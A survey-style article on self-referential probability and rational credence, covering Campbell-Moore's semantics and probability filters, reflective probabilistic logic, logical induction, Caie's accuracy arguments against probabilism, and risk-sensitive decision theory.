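Campbell-Moore proves that the Kripkean semantics can satisfy the condition, reformulated for ranges. The lower end of the range for "some number has the property" must be the limit, as n grows, of the lower ends for "one of 0 to n has it", and likewise for the upper ends. This holds at every fixed point if the measures at the worlds are countably additive. The proof relies on every world containing only the standard numbers, so that an existential claim is true at a world only if some particular instance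 is true there. The worlds where the claim is true are then the union of a growing series of sets, one for each n. By countable additivity, the measure of the union is the limit of the sets' measures. In the fixed point built up from nothing, ε is undecided at every world, as are the claim that some n has P(ε) ≤ 1 − 1/n and its restriction to any finite set of numbers. All of these get the range from 0 to 1, so the limits match.

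This success depends on the ranges. Campbell-Moore shows in the thesis that no structure with countably additive measures and standard numbers can give every sentence a single probability in the natural way. The proof uses a sentence γ, due to the logician Vann McGee, which denies that the following are all true: γ is certain, it is certain that γ is certain, and so on without end. Suppose γ is false. Then every item in the series is true, and each is also certain. By countable additivity, the whole series is certain to be true, so γ is certain to be false. But the first item is that γ is certain, which is a contradiction. So γ is true. Since this argument works at every world, γ is certain, it is certain that γ is certain, and so on, which is what γ denies. The ω-inconsistency that Cieśliński and colleagues found when they added the Gaifman condition to their axioms is a form of the same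 conflict. Christiano and colleagues avoid it by giving up the Gaifman condition, while Campbell-Moore gives up single values.

### Believing in one's own reflection

The outer reflection principle describes the system from outside. To trust itself, or a successor built the same way, the system should presumably also believe that the principle holds. Under the inner reflection principle, it does so by giving probability 1 to the general claim that, for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

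*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the two principles cannot be combined. Let R be the claim that the system obeys the axioms of probability and that the general claim just stated is true. If the system satisfies outer reflection, it cannot give R any positive probability. It therefore cannot start with a little trust in itself and increase it by repeatedly conditioning on R, as had been hoped.

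We can state the argument using a sentence S that is related to ε. Let S be equivalent to "the probability of D is below 1", where D is the sentence "if R, then S".

1. Suppose R is true and D has probability below 1. By R, it is certain that D has probability below 1. It is therefore certain that S, and so certain that D, which is a contradiction. So R implies that D has probability 1, and hence that S is false.
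2. The system is certain of what step 1 proved. D therefore fails exactly when R is true, so p(D) = 1 − p(R). If p(R) is positive, p(D) is below 1.
3. By outer reflection, the system is then certain that the probability of D is below 1. It is therefore certain of S and so of D, which contradicts step 2.

A system can be certain of its own coherence and satisfy outer reflection, but it must then give probability 0 to the inner principle. It would be certain that it lacks a property it has, which is an awkward basis for approving a successor of the same design.

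A weaker principle requires only that the system's expected value for each of its own estimates equal the estimate, so that possible errors in either direction balance out. Some assignment both satisfies this principle and gives probability 1 to satisfying it. The proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, but also requires that confidence in the principle approach certainty as the assignment being described comes closer to satisfying it. However, self-knowledge under this principle is much vaguer. The balancing requirement alone would allow a system to give π probability 0.6 by giving 0.6 to the possibility that P(π) is 0.4, which makes π true, and 0.4 to the possibility that it is 0.9, which makes π false. The average is 0.6, as required, but the system has no accurate idea of its probability for π.

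### Logical uncertainty

Both theories describe a reasoner who has already finished reasoning. In Campbell-Moore's structures every world contains the standard numbers, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1, including truths that the usual axioms cannot prove. Christiano and colleagues' system can assign intermediate probabilities to statements that its background theory neither proves nor refutes, but it assigns probability 1 to every theorem, however long the shortest proof. Both theories therefore give probability 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular 200-digit number is prime. They bear on logical uncertainty only indirectly, by showing what even a reasoner with unlimited time must give up to have beliefs about its own beliefs.

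Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* deals with the unfinished reasoning itself. Their algorithm, a logical inductor, updates its probabilities day by day while a separate process proves theorems. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. A trading strategy that a computer can run in reasonable (polynomial) time must not be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a pattern in arithmetic is easy to spot but slow to prove case by case. If the prices never reflected it, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying the underpriced sentences, so the inductor must eventually learn the pattern before the proofs arrive.

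In logical induction, sentences like π refer to particular days. For each day n there is a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2", and anyone can settle it later by computing that day's prices. As n increases, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1/2. If these prices kept straying clearly from 1/2, traders could profit by buying the sentences priced below it, which are true, and selling those priced above it, which are false. Traders can't exploit a tiny gap, because the rules require their orders to vary continuously with the price. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues' system does with π. But each day's market involves only finitely many sentences, so the inductor can find suitable prices by search, which makes the procedure computable, though extremely slow.

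The inductor's limiting probabilities don't satisfy the Gaifman condition either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability of a sentence never converges to 0 unless the inductor's background theory refutes the sentence. If that theory is ordinary arithmetic, which cannot prove its own consistency, the limiting probability that some number codes a proof of a contradiction is positive, even though the limiting probability for each particular number is 0.

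## What a rational agent should believe

Philosophers have defended probabilism with two main arguments, one about accuracy and one about betting. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that both need changing for agents who have beliefs about sentences like π, and that the changed versions can require credences that break the axioms of probability.

In the accuracy argument, which James Joyce presented in 1998, the goal of belief is closeness to the truth. True sentences have the value 1 and false ones the value 0, and an agent's inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between its credences and these values. For any credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that obey them and are less inaccurate whichever sentences are true.

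Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation. Credences of 1/4 and 3/4 would be less inaccurate whether π is true (9/8 rather than 5/4) or false (1/8 rather than 1/4), so by the usual argument the agent is irrational. But π is false when the agent's credence in it is 1/2, so the agent's inaccuracy is 1/4. Switching to 1/4 and 3/4 would make π true and raise the agent's inaccuracy to 9/8.

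Caie therefore proposes that an agent should assess each set of credences only in the world that would be actual if the agent had them. Here x is the credence in π and y is the credence in its negation.

- If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)². The lowest possible value is 1/4, at x = 1/2 and y = 1.
- If x is below 1/2, π is true and the inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 1/4.

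An agent who obeys the probability axioms must have y = 1 − x. The lowest inaccuracy such an agent can have is 1/2, when both credences are 1/2. Caie's criterion therefore requires the incoherent pair 1/2 and 1.

### What else the criterion requires

Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 and extended the reply in the thesis. The reply grants the calculation for π and applies the same criterion to other sentences, with unwelcome results:

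- Let A be equivalent to "the probability of A is at most 1/2". The criterion requires credence 1/2 in A. A is then true, but the agent is only half confident of it, so introspection fails.
- Let B be equivalent to "the probability of B is strictly between −1/4 and 1/2". The least inaccurate credence is −1/4. One can stipulate that credences lie between 0 and 1, but accuracy no longer explains why they should.
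- Consider π together with "π or 0 = 1", which is obviously equivalent to it. The criterion requires credence 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second. Campbell-Moore credits this example to Benja Fallenstein.

The first result weakens Caie's overall case against probabilism. Caie also argued that probabilism clashes with introspection, but an agent who gives up probabilism to follow the accuracy criterion loses introspection anyway. A weaker set of axioms couldn't replace probabilism either, because in a sufficiently expressive language, for any credences close enough to the truth values, there is some sentence for which the criterion requires those credences.

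The criterion also depends on how one measures inaccuracy, which connects it to the betting argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair, given its credences, but that guarantees it a loss. For ordinary sentences, an agent avoids Dutch books if and only if its credences obey the axioms. An agent who bets on π is vulnerable whatever its credence. If its credence is c, it considers £c a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if π is true. If c is at least 1/2, π is false and buying the bet loses £c. If c is below 1/2, π is true and selling the bet loses £(1 − c).

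Caie suggested that such an agent should keep its guaranteed loss as small as possible. Campbell-Moore considers several ways to make this precise and settles on the average loss over £1 bets on each sentence. That average is itself a measure of inaccuracy, which uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. The two measures can disagree. Let D be equivalent to "the probability of D is at most 0.5, or it is at most 0.6 and the probability of not-D is at least 0.2". D is true under both of the following pairs of credences:

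| Credences in D and not-D | Sum of squared differences | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

The first pair minimises guaranteed losses and the second minimises squared error, so no agent can do both. One could use absolute differences throughout, but accuracy theorists generally reject that measure because it is not strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if every agent who obeys the axioms expects its own credences to be more accurate than any others. With absolute differences, an agent with credence 0.7 in rain would expect credence 1 to be more accurate.

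The conflict with betting need not trouble Caie, who doesn't think Dutch book arguments have any normative force. The dependence on the accuracy measure is more serious, because the usual accuracy argument supports probabilism on a wide range of measures, while Caie's criterion doesn't determine which credences are rational until someone has chosen a measure. Still, a philosopher who already accepts incoherent credences in π might accept the other results too, so Campbell-Moore also needs to explain where the criterion goes wrong.

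### Accuracy from the agent's current position

Campbell-Moore takes the explanation from Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who distinguish the accuracy of a belief state from the accuracy of the act of adopting it. Caie's criterion assesses the act. On Konek and Levinstein's view, credences should fit the world, and an agent deserves no credit for making the world fit its credences. An agent should instead use its current credences to judge how accurate other credences are.

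An agent can assess its own credences in two ways. The first is to use them as weights when calculating expected inaccuracy. An agent with credence 1/3 in π and 2/3 in its negation will then expect those credences to be the most accurate, as will any agent that obeys the probability axioms, provided the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper. But this method is too permissive. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her credence in heads is 1. Her credences obey the axioms, so she too expects them to be the most accurate.

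Campbell-Moore prefers the second method, in which the agent uses its self-knowledge. An agent that knows its credence in π is 1/3 can work out that π is true, so the most accurate credence is 1. Once it moves to 1, it can work out that π is false and should move to 0, and then back to 1. This is the revision sequence from the theory of truth. The thesis shows more generally that, in a revision theory over a finite probabilistic modal structure, each step gives the credences that the agent estimates to be most accurate, provided the accuracy measure is strictly proper and adds up scores for individual sentences.

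This method never requires negative credences or different credences in equivalent sentences. However, under it, an agent with a single credence in π never reaches a value at which it can stop revising.

The proposal about betting has a similar weakness. Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent should not use its credence in π as its betting price. An agent that knows it has credence 0 in π also knows that π is true, so it should pay up to £1 for the £1 bet. Because π depends on the agent's credences and not on the price it pays, the guaranteed loss disappears. Philosophers already accept that betting prices and credences can differ, for example when the bookmaker knows more than the agent. But anyone who defines credences by betting behaviour can't accept this proposal. It is also strange for an agent to pay nearly £1 for a bet on something it completely disbelieves. If the agent raised its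 credence to match the price, π would become false. Campbell-Moore suggests that perhaps the agent should just accept the mismatch.

### A set of credences that is stable

Revising credence 0 in π gives 1, and revising 1 gives 0, so each undermines itself. An indeterminate credence, represented by the set {0, 1}, is stable because revising each member gives the same set. In a 2018 talk, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, Campbell-Moore recommended imprecise probabilities for people who would change their mind whatever they came to believe.

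In the thesis, Campbell-Moore develops this into a supervaluational semantics, which considers all the permissible interpretations of an unclear expression. Here each interpretation of "probability" gives every sentence a single number at each possible world. Given one interpretation, every sentence is true or false at each world, and the worlds' measures determine new probabilities. Doing this for every interpretation in a set produces a new set, and the original set is stable if the two are the same.

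In the handstand case, where success requires a credence of at least 1/2, {0}, {1} and {0, 1} are all stable. In another example, adapted from Caie, a basketball player assigns probability 0.9 to a situation in which a free throw will succeed if and only if the player's credence in success is below 1/2, and 0.1 to one in which it will succeed regardless. Revising a credence below 1/2 gives 1, and revising any other credence gives 0.1, so {0.1, 1} is stable.

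Every member of a stable set obeys the axioms of probability, so the agent is certain of "π or not π", unlike in the Kripkean construction, which uses interval values. Campbell-Moore stresses that the set as a whole represents the agent's credences. No member is the correct one, because each is wrong by its own standard. The set is coherent because every member is the revision of some member. Many defenders of imprecise credences want sets to include all mixtures of their members, but Campbell-Moore refuses to add 1/2 to {0, 1}, since revising a credence in π never gives 1/2.

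Under this semantics, someone can know all of another person's credences and still have more than one credence in a claim about them. Suppose Ann's credences in heads are {0.1, 0.9} and Owen knows this. The claim "Ann's credence in heads is not at least 1/2" is true for 0.1 and false for 0.9, so Owen's credences in that claim are {0, 1}.

Two chapters develop the approach. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) applies the supervaluational account of truth to rational credences, to find indeterminate states that do not undermine themselves. *Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations*, which the University of Bristol lists for 2026, considers people like Alice, whose credence about her promotion is itself evidence about it. It proposes that when someone's evidence is indeterminate, their credences should be too. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, principles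 of this kind can always be satisfied, so the dilemma disappears, but indeterminacy becomes mandatory.

### From sets to filters

The thesis argues that a stable set always exists because enlarging a set can only enlarge its revision. This argument does not exclude the empty set, which is trivially stable but represents no beliefs. There is a nonempty stable set for π, but there may not be one for the whole language. McGee's sentence γ, which denies that it is certain, certain to be certain, and so on without end, shows why.

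Suppose the agent is certain of a single world, which has only the standard numbers. Every member of a stable set is the revision of another member, which is the revision of another, and so on without end. γ is true on an interpretation exactly if it is false on some interpretation further back. If γ is false on one interpretation, it is true on every interpretation further back. But for γ to be true on the first of those, it must be false on one still further back, which is a contradiction. So γ is true on every interpretation, which is also impossible, because γ can be true on one only if it is false on another. So no nonempty set is stable.

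Campbell-Moore's later model of belief, the probability filter, can handle this case. A filter is a collection of sets of probability functions, each set representing a judgement. For example, if someone thinks sun is more likely than rain, their filter contains the set of all probability functions that make sun more likely than rain. If a set is in the filter, so is every set that contains it, and if two sets are in the filter, so is their overlap. Campbell-Moore introduced the model in *Probability Filters as a Model of Belief* (2021) and developed it in *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026). In the later paper, a gamble is desirable if the functions that give it a positive expected value form a set in the filter.

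Filters can represent states that no set of functions can. Someone might judge that an event has positive probability, but a probability below 1/n for every n. For any finite number of these judgements, some function satisfies them, but no function satisfies them all. This flexibility also helps with γ. Starting with the set of all interpretations and repeatedly revising its members gives a series of nonempty sets, each containing the next, but no nonempty stable set lies inside them all. The filter consisting of these sets and every set that contains one of them is stable, because revising each set in the series gives the next one. For π, this filter contains the judgement that the credence is either 0 or 1, but neither the judgement that it is 0 nor the judgement that it is 1.

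### Suspending judgement

Jack Spencer raised a further objection, which Campbell-Moore's thesis leaves to future work. If an introspective agent's state is the whole set {0, 1}, the agent should be able to recognise this. It could then notice that its credence is not determinately at least 1/2, and the original problem might return.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, accepts that an agent can recognise the state. Bowen, whom Campbell-Moore introduced to the subject, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement on the probabilistic liar. On this view, suspension is a determinate attitude, represented by imprecise credences. The objection then takes a new form, called a revenge problem, which uses a sentence equivalent to "the agent suspends judgement on this sentence or has a credence below 1/2 in it". Suspending judgement makes the sentence true, so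 the agent seems to have reason to believe it. For revenge problems, Bowen allows the agent's attitudes themselves to be indeterminate.

So Bowen needs indeterminacy in the end, but not for π. Campbell-Moore's account is simpler because it uses indeterminacy from the start, but it makes it harder to say what Alice's boss would see. The boss will either promote Alice or not, and if her state determinately produces one result, she can work out which.

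### Can accuracy justify imprecision?

Most defenders of imprecise credences have a different motive. They think some evidence is too unspecific to justify a single number. For example, someone might know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that a concern for accuracy could never require imprecise credences in such cases.

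Suppose accuracy is a number from 0 to 1. As a precise credence in heads goes from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads goes continuously from 0 to 1. Some precise credence must therefore be as accurate as the imprecise state if the coin lands heads. If the two differed in accuracy for tails, one would be more accurate for tails and equally accurate for heads. Schoenfield assumes that an acceptable measure never ranks states made up of probability functions this way. The two must therefore be equally accurate for tails as well, so accuracy gives no reason to insist on the imprecise one. Schoenfield argues for a similar conclusion about non-numerical measures, and Dominik Berger and Nilanjan Das reach a similarly negative conclusion.

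The proof treats how the coin lands as independent of the agent's credence, but the truth value of π depends on that credence. Even so, if we hold the truth value of π fixed when comparing accuracy, some precise credence does as well as {0, 1}. Unlike {0, 1}, that credence is unstable, but stability is different from accuracy. Anyone who thinks rationality requires {0, 1} must either count stability as a separate requirement or find an accuracy measure that rewards it.

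Campbell-Moore has only sketched such a measure. In her thesis, she notes that no strictly proper measure can give each imprecise state a single number, and suggests scoring a set of credences by the set of its members' scores. Revising a set then means replacing each member with the credences that are most accurate by that member's estimate. She hopes that the stable sets will be those that minimise inaccuracy by their own estimate, but says it is unclear what minimising a set of numbers means. She does not claim there that {0, 1} is more accurate than every precise credence. *Strict Propriety Is Weak* (2021) argues that strict propriety follows from weaker assumptions, which strengthens the accuracy argument for ordinary credences but does not extend it to imprecise ones. The definition of a probability filter doesn't involve accuracy.

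### Risk and self-undermining advice

In work on risk, Campbell-Moore finds a related kind of undermining that doesn't involve a self-referential sentence. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2020), Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argue that a kind of risk-avoidance defended as rational by the philosopher Lara Buchak is inconsistent with the natural thought that there is something epistemically wrong with avoiding evidence, at least in ideal cases.

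This example is not from their paper. On Buchak's theory, a bet that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth r(p), where the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². Suppose its credence in H is 0.9, and it can choose between a bet that pays 1 if H is true and a sure 0.8. The bet is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent takes it.

The agent can now take a free test before it chooses. The result will be negative with probability 0.1, which would lower the agent's credence in H to 0.85. Otherwise, its credence will rise to about 0.906.

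1. After a negative result, the bet is worth 0.85² = 0.7225, so the agent will take the sure 0.8.
2. After a positive result, the bet is worth about 0.82, so the agent will take the bet.
3. Viewed from before the test, this plan yields at least 0.8 with probability 0.915, and yields 1 with probability 0.815.
4. The theory weights each improvement on the worst outcome by r of the probability of getting at least that much. The plan is worth 0.8 × 0.915² + 0.2 × 0.815², or about 0.803.

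The agent declines the free test because 0.803 is less than 0.81. An agent who maximises expected value has no such reason to decline, because it would value the bet at 0.85 even after a negative result and so would take the bet whatever the result.

*Accurate Updating for the Risk Sensitive* (2020) examines how an agent who may rationally avoid risk should change their beliefs in pursuit of accuracy. Philosophers have tried to justify particular updating rules as the best means to accurate credences. Their arguments assume that an agent should judge means by their expected value, so they don't automatically apply to a risk-avoiding agent.

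*Choosing How to Choose* (2025), written with Jason Konek and Richard Pettigrew, applies decision theories to choosing a strategy for the decisions an agent might face. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, theories that accommodate risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about those decisions, because they give specific advice and also condemn it. The figures above show how this can happen if the choices after a negative and a positive result are treated as two decisions the agent might face. Following the theory's advice in each decision is a strategy worth 0.803, while always taking the bet is worth 0.81. The agent could commit in advance to always betting, but after a negative result it would then have to take a bet it values at 0.7225 instead of a sure 0.8.
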